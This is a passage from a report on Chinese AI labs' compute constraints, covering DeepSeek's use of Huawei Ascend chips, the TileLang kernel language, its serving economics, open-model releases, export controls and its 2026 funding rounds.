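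insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) attributes the story to three unnamed sources. The story is still compatible with Huawei's success earlier that year, because Huawei could choose a model to fit the chip and had the people who wrote CANN on staff. DeepSeek had to make its own model work on an unfamiliar system while its rivals were releasing new models.

By the end of 2025, China Telecom had trained the TeleChat3 models from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips. The largest has 1.1 trillion parameters and was trained on 8,192 chips. This is the best evidence that a company other than Huawei can train large models on Ascends, but nearly a third of the TeleChat3 report's authors work for Huawei.

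The Information reported in September 2025 that Alibaba had begun training smaller models on its own chips and that Baidu was testing its Kunlun chips for new versions of Ernie.

### Which 2026 models trained on Chinese chips

Reports differ on whether DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* gives a narrower account, taken from Reuters. Huawei said its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, and DeepSeek didn't say whether it had also used Nvidia chips. "Part" could mean most of the run or only a short final stage, and Huawei's claim doesn't cover V4-Pro.

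The evidence for inference is much stronger. Huawei's engineers presented the software for V4 in a livestream hours after the model's release, according to Chow and Chen. Shan and colleagues found that CANN and CUDA were the only systems that ran V4 well that day, and that DeepSeek was already serving some paying customers from Huawei chips. Only CUDA had worked on the first day when V3 and R1 came out.

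By December, DeepSeek was handling substantial traffic for V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950. It published the software and figures from two hours of operation, which TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) summarises. Requests averaged 98,000 tokens of input, half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and each then arrived at about 138 tokens a second. Caching helped a lot with the quick start, because the system had already processed most of the input for earlier requests. Even so, the figures come from real customer traffic on a recent model, and DeepSeek reported them rather than Huawei.

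The Shenzhen institute's work on V4-Pro, which received attention as a training success, started from DeepSeek's finished model. The institute taught the model to solve planning problems such as scheduling deliveries, using about 10,000 examples in the last stage, and the model's average test score rose from 70% to 77%. Tom's Hardware, which describes the team as led by Huawei, points out that such work doesn't show that the chips can train a leading model from scratch. Feng (2026) wrote in June, in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at inference but were struggling with training.

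Z.ai said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend chips. The evidence suggests that it uses Chinese-made chips to run its main language models rather than to train them. It uses more than 100,000 such chips for inference. *SLAI T-Rex* lists GLM-5 among the models whose later training relied on systems built for Nvidia's or Google's chips, though only in a brief survey of earlier work.

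Developers have trained smaller models on other Chinese chips. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an image generator trained on 224 of Hygon's accelerators. Because Hygon's software is compatible with AMD's, much of the PyTorch code could run once the developers had repaired some operations and tuned others.

| Model | What Chinese chips did | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra and Pangu Ultra MoE | All the training, on Ascends | Huawei |
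| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Part of the training, on Ascends | Huawei, through Reuters |
| TeleChat3-MoE | All the training, on Ascends | China Telecom and Huawei |
| iFlytek Spark 3.5 | Training, on Ascends | iFlytek |
| GLM-Image | All the training, on Ascends | Z.ai |
| JuZhou 1.0 | All the training, on Hygon chips | Its developers |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Further training of the finished model, on Ascends | Shenzhen Loop Area Institute |
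| DeepSeek R2 | Failed attempt at training, on Ascends | Unnamed sources in the Financial Times |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Inference for customers, on Ascends | DeepSeek |
| Z.ai's GLM language models | Inference for customers | Z.ai |

None of the full training runs in the table produced a flagship language model from the eight developers most relevant to this report. DeepSeek's V5 could be the first. According to Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026), the company plans to use the Ascend 950 as its main training chip in 2027. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the plan to unnamed industry sources cited by a Chinese financial newspaper.

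### TileLang and the claimed loss of 1 to 2 percent

DeepSeek is trying to avoid writing every kernel twice. TileLang is an open-source language, similar to Python, in which a programmer specifies the operations on each tile of data, such as copying it to fast memory or multiplying it by another tile. Separate instructions control how the work runs in parallel, which steps overlap and how data is arranged in memory. *TileLang* (2025) describes a compiler that translates the program first into a general intermediate form and then into code for a particular chip. A lab can therefore reuse much of a kernel on another chip, though it may have to tune the slowest parts again.

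*DeepSeek-V4* had already described how the lab writes kernels this way. Working with Huawei, DeepSeek developed TileLang support for Ascend chips and released it in September 2026. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026) quotes DeepSeek as saying that TileLang offers "a simpler programming model" than CUDA.

According to Zhang, the unconfirmed minutes of DeepSeek's July investor meeting state that TileLang makes inference much more efficient, with a performance loss of only 1% to 2%. This probably means that a TileLang kernel runs 1% to 2% slower than one an expert wrote by hand for the same chip. It can't mean that an Ascend comes within 2% of Nvidia's best chip, because the Nvidia chip's peak speed is several times higher.

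Such a small loss is plausible for inference with DeepSeek's own models, because DeepSeek can tune for the exact table sizes they use and TileLang gives it control over where the data go. The loss is less likely to be this small for every kernel. AMD's engineers first used TileLang for V4's attention but switched to Triton in a later round of speed improvements. The minutes give no figure for training.

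### Is software or the number of chips the tighter limit?

Better software can substitute for many chips if a lab starts from the public settings. The Shenzhen institute's improvements raised output as much as tripling its number of 910Cs would have. But the gains shrink as the software improves. Going from the institute's 34% to the 52% that Huawei achieved with a simpler model would raise output by another half. By contrast, the 160,000 Ascend 950DTs that DeepSeek wants for Inner Mongolia equal about 80,000 H100s, around four times the computing power it reportedly had in July.

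Labs can also share software easily, whereas a chip that goes to one lab isn't available to the others. On the day of the TileLang release, DeepSeek published Ascend versions of its libraries for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between the experts in mixture-of-experts models. Every Chinese lab can now use them.

For inference, the number of chips is now a tighter limit than software. According to the July minutes, production capacity was the main constraint, and most software problems were expected to be solved within a year. DeepSeek had a reason to reassure its investors, but it has since used Ascend chips to serve customers. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, also consider Huawei's software mature and write that DeepSeek can't buy the compute it needs.

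For training a flagship model from scratch, software and reliability still look like a tighter limit than the number of chips, because more chips don't help with a run that keeps failing. Only Huawei and companies working closely with it have described successful runs of this size in detail. Huawei expects its systems to be widely used for training in 2027, which suggests that even Huawei doesn't think they are yet.

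More Huawei Ascend chips can still help a lab's training indirectly. A lab that moves its users to Ascends can train on the Nvidia chips that had served them, though the November rule on renting abroad leaves many labs with fewer Nvidia chips to free up. Once a lab has moved all its users, extra Ascends will speed up training only if the lab can train on them.

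## Research, products and open models: how labs divide scarce chips

Every lab has to divide its chips between serving users, which earns money today, and running experiments, which earns nothing for months but can lead to a better model that attracts more users. A lab that can't get more chips has to take them from one use to give more to the other.

### What a chip can earn from users

DeepSeek published figures for one day of serving its V3 and R1 models, from noon on 27 February 2025 to noon on the 28th. According to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*, the service used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight H800s, and 278 servers at its busiest. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip per hour:

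226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072 a day

The models processed 608 billion input tokens that day and generated 168 billion output tokens. The system had already processed and stored more than half of the input, and DeepSeek charges less for stored input. The table applies R1's prices to all of these tokens, as listed in Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*.

| | Tokens | Price per million | Revenue |
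|---|---|---|---|
| Input already stored | 342 billion | $0.14 | $48,000 |
| New input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,000 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $368,000 |
| Total | 776 billion | | $562,000 |

DeepSeek's exact total was $562,027, 545% more than the cost. Companies usually state margin as a share of revenue, which would make it 84.5%.

DeepSeek never earned this much because it charged less for V3 than for R1, gave discounts at night and let people use its website and app for free. The cost figure also leaves out salaries and research. The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* puts the theoretical revenue at just over $200 million a year and reports that DeepSeek called its actual revenue substantially lower. Still, DeepSeek could have covered the rent on its chips with only 15.5% of the theoretical revenue.

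The figures also give a rough price for research. At the theoretical rate, each H800 earned $12.91 an hour. V3's final training run took 2,788,000 chip-hours, as many as the service used in 64 days:

2,788,000 × $12.91 ≈ $36 million

By this measure, training V3 cost DeepSeek more than six times the $5.6 million rental value of the chip hours it used, assuming DeepSeek could have found enough paying customers for those hours. But the income came from V3 and from R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, so without the training run it would have had much less to sell.

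### DeepSeek's priorities

In the July 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, Liang said cloud services weren't DeepSeek's main goal. The interviewer described DeepSeek as the only one of China's seven large-model start-ups that did research without also building consumer apps. Anyone on the team could use the training cluster without approval.

DeepSeek's chatbot app became hugely popular in early 2025. At the July 2026 investor meeting, Liang reportedly said the lab had put so little work into its consumer products that it considered closing them in 2025. It kept them because users were so loyal, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*.

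The Low Down, a newsletter that translated part of a leaked transcript of the meeting, warns that Liang hasn't confirmed it. But *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended a funding round days after the remarks spread, which suggests they weren't invented.

DeepSeek's main source of income is its API, which lets other companies' software send text to a model for a fee per token. Liang hoped for a few hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026. The Information (2026) put annualised revenue at $400 million or more in June, about twice the theoretical figure from February 2025. In the transcript, Liang describes API sales as a fallback. If technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could concentrate on them, and he thought they would be enough to support a listed company.

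At the busiest time, DeepSeek used 2,224 H800s in 278 servers to serve users, slightly more than the 2,048 it used to train V3. If DeepSeek had only these and its 10,000 older A100s, serving users took 41% of its computing power at the peak. If SemiAnalysis's much higher estimate of DeepSeek's chip count was right, the share was about 8%. SemiAnalysis also believed that DeepSeek shared its chips with High-Flyer, which used some of them for trading.

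According to its post, DeepSeek uses all of these servers for users in the daytime and moves some of them to research and training at night, when fewer people are online. This reduces the conflict between research and service, because chips that would otherwise sit idle can run experiments.

According to The Low Down's transcript, Liang said that early work on continual learning, in which models keep learning from experience after their main training, needs very few chips. That work mostly needs ideas. But Yicai, a Chinese business news service, reports that at the same meeting he called computing power the main limit on the team, which knew how it wanted to train its models. Both remarks can be true because a researcher can try an idea on a few chips, but finding out whether it works in a large model takes thousands.

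### Labs with more customers to serve

The other start-ups focused more on products. Moonshot became known for its Kimi chatbot and also sells access to its models. MiniMax vice-president Xue (2026) summed up the company's aim as sharing intelligence with users worldwide. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax earned most of its revenue from apps, including the companion app Talkie and the video generator Hailuo.

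In 2024, Z.ai earned about 85% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers, according to its listing documents. These customers supply the chips, so Z.ai can sell to them without using many of its own. It has since sold much more access to models on its own cluster, so it had to restrict sign-ups when it ran short of computing power in February 2026.

But a lab can sell products without doing less research. In the first half of 2026, Z.ai spent more than twice its revenue on research and development, so its investors had to pay for most of it.

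Selling is also less profitable than DeepSeek's theoretical margin suggests, which leaves less money for research. MiniMax's cost of sales was $95.8 million in the same half-year, or 82% of revenue, compared with 15.5% in DeepSeek's calculation. The two figures are not directly comparable, because DeepSeek counted only the rent on its chips and assumed that every user paid.

Alibaba and Tencent also have to consider cloud customers. In November 2025 Tencent told investors that it had enough AI chips for its own products and that the shortage limited what it could rent out, so it evidently put its own needs first. Alibaba said the same month that it couldn't install servers fast enough to meet customers' orders. Its cloud also supplies MiniMax, so Alibaba's decisions about its own chips affect how much computing power a rival lab can get.

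| Developer | What its chips do besides research | Who paid for its research |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | API for businesses, free chatbot | Liang and High-Flyer, with outside investors since June 2026 |
| Moonshot | Kimi chatbot, model access | Venture investors |
| Z.ai | Model access | Venture investors, then shareholders |
| MiniMax | Apps, video generation, model access | Venture investors, then shareholders |
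| Alibaba | Cloud customers, shopping, Qwen services | Profits from other businesses |
| Tencent | Advertising, WeChat, cloud customers | Profits from other businesses |

### Evidence of the shortage

In early February 2025, two weeks after R1 made DeepSeek famous, the company stopped letting API customers add credit because it was short of server capacity (Reuters, *DeepSeek temporarily suspends API service top-ups*, 2025). It started selling credit again after nearly three weeks but warned that capacity would remain tight in the daytime (The Japan Times, 2025).

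DeepSeek was therefore turning away paying customers in the same month that it calculated a 545% margin. A company in that position would gladly rent more chips at $2 an hour, so lack of money can hardly explain the suspension. But export controls may not have caused it either. Demand had surged within days, and any lab would have needed time to add servers. Chinese companies could still legally buy the H20, which is good at inference. DeepSeek may also have had other chips that it preferred to keep for research.

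Lin Junyang (Justin Lin) of Alibaba's Qwen team said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that OpenAI and others were putting huge amounts of computing power into research on next-generation models, while Chinese labs were "stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand". Serving users already took up the vast majority of their compute, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on inference in 2024.

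Lin gave no figures, and his remark may fit Alibaba better than a start-up with fewer users. He also led a research team that competed with other parts of the company for chips, so he had a reason to stress how few were left for research. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, agreed that China should put more resources into basic research and fewer into deployment. But he thought Chinese labs were also unwilling to take risks, which more chips alone wouldn't fix.

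The shortage led DeepSeek to set new limits for free users on 16 November 2026. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) reports that some people used up their daily allowance in less than two hours. The longest input fell to about 40,000 characters, and users could no longer continue long conversations after seven days without activity, or in some cases after 72 hours. Long conversations are an obvious thing to limit because the model has to keep or rebuild a large cache for each one.

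21st Century Business Herald, a Chinese newspaper, called these the first limits on free users since DeepSeek's founding. It also mentioned narrower limits from May, which it thought DeepSeek had aimed at people using automated programs to exploit the free service.

The new limits didn't apply to the API, which has separate rules. DeepSeek protected its paying customers, and perhaps its training runs, by restricting users who brought in no money. An industry insider told Yicai Global that the company may have to make trade-offs among all three uses.

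On the same day, the United States announced its rule on renting chips abroad (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). The rule is unlikely to have caused the limits, because DeepSeek's service problems had started earlier. Its status page recorded at least five disruptions from the beginning of October, including a five-hour outage on 15 October. Demand had also risen quickly. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use many companies' models, weekly traffic for V4.1-Flash grew from 15.8 trillion tokens in mid-September to 59.2 trillion in mid-November.

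That is about 11 times as many tokens a day as all of DeepSeek's own services handled in February 2025, though V4.1-Flash needs less than half as much computation per token as V3. OpenRouter's total may also include tokens generated on other companies' chips, since other companies can run a model once a lab publishes it.

### Letting others supply the chips

A cloud company can download an open-weight model, run it on its own chips and sell access to it, and a bank or government office can run it on its own servers. The lab that built the model doesn't need any chips to serve these users.

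A lab doesn't necessarily earn anything from the people who use its open models. DeepSeek has released its models since R1 under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use them commercially for free. After R1 appeared, many Chinese companies and government bodies connected it to their internal systems. ChinaTalk points out that DeepSeek earns nothing from customers who run the model themselves, so its business income must come from those who use the API.

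Releasing an open model loses a lab much less money if it has no spare chips. Suppose a cloud company sells $1 million worth of tokens from the model. A lab with idle chips could have served those customers itself and, at DeepSeek's theoretical margin, kept about $845,000 after paying for the chips. A lab whose chips were all busy couldn't have served them, so it loses only the licence fee it could have charged the cloud company.

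Open release can also get around part of the export controls. A cloud company in the United States can run a DeepSeek model on Nvidia's newest chips, which DeepSeek itself can't buy. Open release helps less inside China, because a Chinese cloud company running the model draws on the same limited national supply of chips.

But free copies of a model can also force the lab to lower its own prices, since any host with cheaper chips or better software can undercut it. In *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, his annotated translation of the meeting, Wu (2026) expects this competition to make models interchangeable and cheap. Liang claimed that openness hadn't reduced DeepSeek's share of the business and might have increased it. Wu notes that nobody can check this claim, because nobody knows how DeepSeek would have done with closed models.

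Releasing a model openly can worsen a lab's chip shortage. R1's fame brought so many users to DeepSeek's own service that the company had to stop selling credit, even though other companies were free to host the model.

Labs also have reasons unrelated to chips for publishing their models. In 2024 Liang said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing and earned respect, which helped it attract researchers. He thought secrecy wouldn't protect a lab for long and that DeepSeek's real advantage was its team's experience. According to a podcast episode summarised by Brapodd, a Swedish podcast directory, openness also gives researchers public credit for their work and serves as marketing. Alibaba benefits more directly, because customers who choose an open Qwen model may rent Alibaba's servers to run it.

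### Did the controls make China's AI more open?

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looks for a connection between American restrictions and Chinese interest in open models. It counts "forks" on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A fork is a copy that a user makes of someone else's project in order to work on it.

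The team examined the weeks around four events: the export control packages of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, and the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which mainly subsidised American chip factories. They compared projects related to language models with other projects, and forks from China with forks from the United States.

Weekly forks of language-model projects rose by an average of 143 per thousand projects in the Chinese group and 12 per thousand in the American group. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly limited access to computing power.

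A serious weakness of the method is that Jin and colleagues inferred the country from the time of day. They counted forks up to hour 17 as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub's records use Universal Time, so the "Chinese" hours run from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing, but they also include Europe's whole working day and the morning in New York. A worldwide rise in interest would show up mostly in the Chinese group, which covers three quarters of the day. If forks were spread evenly over the day, that alone would produce a threefold difference, compared with the measured twelvefold difference.

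Other events could explain some of the rest. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, within five weeks of that month's export controls, and a popular Chinese model would attract Chinese programmers even without new controls.

Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese researchers published more papers on saving computing power after October 2022, relative to American researchers. They compared numbers of papers rather than shares, so the general growth of Chinese AI research probably accounts for part of the increase.

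The paper presents its results only as associations. Even if the controls did cause the extra forks, data on what programmers chose to copy doesn't explain why a lab decided to publish a model. The paper's own review of policy documents also shows that Chinese government plans had encouraged open-source software long before the chip controls.

### Scarcity, money or Liang's aims?

Liang probably chose to focus DeepSeek on research before chip shortages became his main problem. In May 2023, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) reported that High-Flyer had set up DeepSeek to investigate artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental tasks), and that it wanted to do more than copy ChatGPT. The first export controls were seven months old by then, but High-Flyer already had its 10,000 A100s, and Chinese companies could still legally buy the H800.

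Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax faced the same export controls and built products from early on, so a shortage of chips doesn't force a lab to put research first. It could just as well push a lab toward products, since a company with few chips may need to earn as much as possible from each one.

Funding explains more of the difference. Until 2026 DeepSeek relied on Liang's wealth and had no outside investors asking for sales figures, while the other start-ups had to persuade venture funds, and later stock markets, that people would pay for their models. But this funding only made DeepSeek's choice possible. ByteDance and Tencent had far larger profits and still concentrated on products, so Liang's own aims must have mattered a great deal.

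DeepSeek's response to the November shortage also fits this view. It gave its heaviest users daily limits and no way to buy more, though some told Yicai they were willing to pay. A company trying to earn as much as possible from scarce chips would have charged them. DeepSeek's approach may change, since a developer found references to a "Coding Plan" in the website's code. At the July meeting, Liang told his new investors that DeepSeek could pursue both research and commercial success, and that it might one day have to depend on revenue from business customers. If DeepSeek introduces subscriptions now that it has outside shareholders, that would suggest it held back earlier partly because it had none.

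Chip scarcity more plausibly explains open release, because a lab with few chips loses less by giving a model away. Yet Meta published its Llama models while it had some of the largest chip stocks in the world, and Alibaba released more than 100 open models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024. According to Jin and colleagues, Moonshot and Z.ai moved from a mix of open and closed models towards more open ones. A chip shortage may have been the reason, but both labs had also just seen openness improve DeepSeek's reputation.

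Chinese labs split a limited supply of chips, and their number worsens the shortage at each one. Liang complained at the July meeting that far too many Chinese companies were building general-purpose models and doing much the same work, while the United States had perhaps three such companies. He expected only three or four serious competitors to remain in China. If he is right and the survivors take over the others' chips, each will have more computing power for research and users even if China's total stays the same.

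## DeepSeek's claim that money was never the problem

In July 2024, a journalist from Waves, a Chinese business publication, asked Liang Wenfeng whether DeepSeek planned to raise capital. Liang said it had no such plans in the short term. In ChinaTalk's translation, he added that "money has never been the problem for us" and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek was then just over a year old and was funded by High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund. It raised more than 50 billion yuan less than two years later.

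Liang said only that money had never been the problem "for us", and he did think it was a problem for the other start-ups. All six of DeepSeek's main rivals were burning through money, and he expected two or three to survive. But he did not think China as a whole lacked capital. Earlier in the interview, the journalist had suggested that most Chinese companies couldn't afford to do research without thinking about revenue first. Liang replied that the profits of ByteDance and Tencent were not low by world standards, and that what Chinese innovation lacked was confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people.

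As an argument about DeepSeek alone, the claim rests on three premises:

- DeepSeek has as much money as it can put to good use.
- More or better chips would improve its models.
- The American controls are what keep those chips from DeepSeek.

If DeepSeek couldn't afford more chips even at ordinary prices, lifting the controls would do little for it. If it lacked ideas or data, neither chips nor money would help much. If it could get more chips by paying more, money would be part of the problem.

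### The hedge fund's money

Liang had sounded less relaxed in May 2023, when Yu asked who would pay for DeepSeek's research. He called High-Flyer "one of our funders" and said its research budget was adequate. High-Flyer also gave hundreds of millions of yuan a year to charity and could redirect some of that. But he was also talking to other possible funders, and venture capital was hard to get because DeepSeek wanted to do research first, while venture investors wanted products soon so that they could eventually sell their stakes.

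DeepSeek exaggerated in saying that money was "never" the problem, because it had looked for outside funding and had not found it on terms that suited Liang. But that doesn't mean DeepSeek was short of money. Yu put the cost of entering the field at about 50 million yuan, plus 10 million for each training run. High-Flyer had already spent 20 times that entry cost on its cluster of 10,000 A100s.

ChinaTalk values High-Flyer at $8 billion, which is presumably the money it manages for clients. A hedge fund can spend only its fees and its own profits on a side project. Suppose High-Flyer charges 1% a year plus a fifth of its clients' gains, and the gains are 15% (these terms are only an assumption):

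$8 billion × (1% + 3%) = $320 million a year

High-Flyer would have to pay its own staff and taxes out of this. Even so, the sum is several times the $25 million to $58 million that DeepSeek may have spent on research computing for V3, if V3's final run took up the usual share. Liang could plausibly say he had enough money for models of that size.

Liang also turned money down. After R1 made DeepSeek famous, Tencent, Alibaba and other companies tried to invest, according to GZERO Media's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment for now*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Liang was reportedly reluctant because investors might want to change DeepSeek's policy of giving its models away. This is better evidence than the interview because he had to give up money. But it shows only that he valued his independence more than what the extra money would have bought.

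### Would more chips have helped?

DeepSeek could certainly have used more chips. Liang told Yu that researchers always want more computing power, because after every small experiment they want to run a larger one. In 2024 he estimated that Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the best foreign labs to get the same result.

It is less clear that chips were what DeepSeek needed most. Liang also said in 2024 that more investment doesn't produce more innovation, because if it did, the big companies would already have monopolised innovation. The same objection applies to chips, since ByteDance and Alibaba had more of them than DeepSeek and, by his account, mostly copied. His position is consistent only if chips help labs that already have good ideas to test, as he presumably thought DeepSeek did.

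The premise about the controls is the weakest of the three. By July 2024, Chinese companies had been unable to buy the H800 legally for nine months, but they could still buy the H20 or rent H100s abroad, in Malaysia for example. The H20 was an expensive source of training compute, but a lab with unlimited money could have bought it anyway. Of the three imaginary labs, DeepSeek looked more like Lab B, which faces inflated prices, than Lab A, which can't buy more chips at any price.

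Liang may have had good reasons to avoid both routes. DeepSeek's engineers had tuned their software to their own cluster, which the whole team could use freely, and a rented cluster abroad might have been harder to tune and share in the same way. Still, "bans are the problem" meant that bans kept DeepSeek from buying the chips it wanted and that the company didn't want to pay for the alternatives.

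### Two rounds in one year

DeepSeek's first funding round began in April 2026 and surprised even very competitive investors, who had not expected the company ever to take outside money (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek Financing Story*). Until then, Liang had followed a rule of no fundraising, no stock-market listing and no commercialisation, according to the Chinese technology outlet Guiji Guancha Pro (2026). He invested 20 billion yuan himself, while Tencent invested 10 billion and CATL 5 billion.

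| Date in 2026 | Event | Amount, yuan | Valuation before the new money, yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May or June | First round closes | Over 50 billion | 367.5 billion |
| Late July | DeepSeek suspends the second round | At least 10 billion sought | At least 480 billion |
| Early August | Second round resumes | 50 billion sought | About 500 billion |
| November | Company records show the new investors | Reportedly 105.5 billion | About 510 billion |

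(Sources disagree on when the first round closed. Zhang gives late May, while Fan and Li give June. An English version of the leaked minutes by the news site 36Kr makes the yuan sums in its introduction ten times too large.)

Investors offered more than 100 billion yuan for the first round, twice what DeepSeek took, according to Caijing's *报道：DeepSeek重启融资，投前估值5000亿元*. DeepSeek at first wanted at least 5 billion yuan from each investor, but later accepted 1.5 billion because few Chinese funds could meet that minimum. Liang's main condition was that investors must not poach his staff or encourage them to start their own companies.

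Liang was just as demanding in the second round. STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, reported on 19 November that DeepSeek vetted the people behind the funds and rejected one backer whom several funds had been courting. Investors who asked for better terms mostly heard there was no room to negotiate. The investors hold their shares through a partnership managed by a company 99% owned by Liang.

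A company that can treat investors like this isn't short of willing backers, but DeepSeek still decided to take their money. Fan and Li report that it wanted the second round partly to expand its computing capacity, which makes sense only if more money could buy more computing power.

### What Liang told investors

The most detailed evidence of Liang's thinking in 2026 comes from the leaked minutes of an online meeting with investors in the first round. The meeting took place in mid-May, according to Liu, and the minutes leaked in July. When Zhang reported on them for Yicai on 23 July, neither DeepSeek nor Liang had confirmed that they were authentic.

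The leaked minutes are probably genuine. Liu described a four-hour meeting in June, a month before the leak, and quoted Liang as calling his staff a group of very ordinary people. ChinaTalk found Liang stressing the same point in the minutes. Fan and Li's sources also blame the leak in part for the suspension of the second round. The exact wording is less reliable because the recording was transcribed and then translated.

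Some of the remarks support his old claim. According to the minutes, chips were so hard to buy that spending 20 billion yuan on them in a year would be an outstanding result. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to the bigger internet companies. Even at 250,000 yuan each, Huawei's current asking price for the more expensive version, the 950DT, those chips would cost about 4 billion yuan, or 8% of the first round. Huawei was evidently rationing its chips, and DeepSeek could have paid for many more.

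Other remarks by Liang suggest that money is a constraint. "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," he said, according to Zhang's account. He mentioned both the restrictions on buying chips and China's lower capital investment in AI. He also said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model with 800 billion active parameters, even if it spent all its new funds on computing power.

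That last statement sounds too pessimistic if it refers only to the final run, since renting the chips for even the longest version would cost about a third of the $7.4 billion that DeepSeek had just raised. But Liang may have been thinking of the roughly $18 billion needed to buy enough chips to finish in 90 days, or of the experiments that have to come before the final run.

According to the minutes, most of the hardware behind DeepSeek's 20,000 H-series equivalents had arrived in the previous two months. Unless Liang left some chips out, DeepSeek would have had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 before the spring of 2026. This is much closer to the 5,200 H100-equivalents it had acknowledged than to SemiAnalysis's estimate of 27,600. The chips also arrived before the funding round closed, so DeepSeek could apparently order them without the new investors' money.

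### Which limit comes first

It can be true both that 50 billion yuan is too little and that 20 billion a year is more than one can spend, because the first remark is about the total bill and the second is about how fast chips become available. The next table uses the figure of $18 billion (about 120 billion yuan) for the largest model.

| | Yuan | Years to spend it on chips, at 20 billion a year |
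|---|---|---|
| First round | 50 billion | 2.5 |
| Enough chips for the largest model | About 120 billion | 6 |
| Both rounds together | 155.5 billion | Nearly 8 |

In May 2026 DeepSeek had less than half the money for such a cluster. But at the pace Liang described, spending even that on chips would have taken until late 2028. Another 50 billion yuan would not have bought it more chips before then, whereas a larger supply would have helped immediately. Chips were therefore the limit for about the next two years. After the second round, DeepSeek could pay for the whole cluster, at least at ordinary prices.

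DeepSeek was short of computing power the week that round appeared in the company records. On 16 November it set new limits for free users because of the shortage, and three days later STAR Market Daily reported the new investors. This is only weak evidence that the chips were unavailable, because no company in any country can turn money into working servers within days.

The conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 20 billion, which comes from a rough remark in unconfirmed minutes. The figure may reflect what DeepSeek could buy at prices it considered acceptable. ChinaTalk reports that Liang told investors the bigger internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If he meant smuggled Nvidia chips, more money would have bought more of them. The figure may also leave out chips rented abroad, a practice that was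 still legal at the time.

DeepSeek wants 160,000 Huawei chips for a data centre it plans to build in Inner Mongolia. They would cost at least 40 billion yuan at the current asking price. If Huawei delivers them within a year, chip supply was much less limited than Liang thought.

### Money can buy things other than chips

Liang's claim fits poorly with what he said about data for the final stage of training. American export controls don't stop a Chinese company from paying experts to write and label examples. But when an investor asked about DeepSeek's research priorities, Liang said that with its level of capital "we can't support the cost of so much high-quality annotation", according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026). He explained that good annotation costs as much in China as in the United States, so DeepSeek labelled the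 cheaper data first. Half of its core researchers were working on labelling.

By his own account, money was the problem here, but two questions later he seemed to say the opposite. Asked whether DeepSeek would spend more on this stage of training after the fundraising, he said its existing capital was enough to expand as fast as possible, and that the pace "has a ceiling that isn't set by money or cards" (cards are AI chips). He said American companies had started earlier and Chinese labs needed time. He expected the Chinese labs to have dealt with the problem fairly well within a year.

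Perhaps he meant that DeepSeek couldn't match American spending on data but could already pay for as much as its staff could organise. That would make time the limit, at least for now. Either way, his answers don't fit with another remark in the minutes, that computing power explains all the differences between the two countries in talent, models and applications. A lab with twice as many chips would still need to obtain its data.

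### Did Liang change his mind?

Mostly the scale changed. In 2024 DeepSeek was preparing V3, whose final training run cost less than $6 million in chip time. In 2026 Liang was comparing himself with companies whose largest models might need hundreds of times as much. A hedge fund that could easily pay for V3 couldn't pay for that, so Liang no longer had enough money, even though his reasoning hadn't changed.

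The terms investors offered changed as well. In 2023 the investors he met wanted products and a way to sell their stakes. By 2026 they were competing to buy shares in a company that told them it would put research first, and they accepted almost no say in it. He could now raise money while giving up very little of his independence, which he had earlier refused to trade for capital. He may also have wanted shares with a market value to help keep his staff, since he told investors that a stable team mattered more than money or resources.

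He seems to have changed his mind about what China lacks. In 2024 he said it lacked confidence and organisation, and definitely not capital. Two years later he counted lower investment among the country's disadvantages. DeepSeek's success may have supplied the confidence in between, leaving resources as the next limit, though nothing in the minutes suggests that he put it that way.

### Talking to the press and to investors

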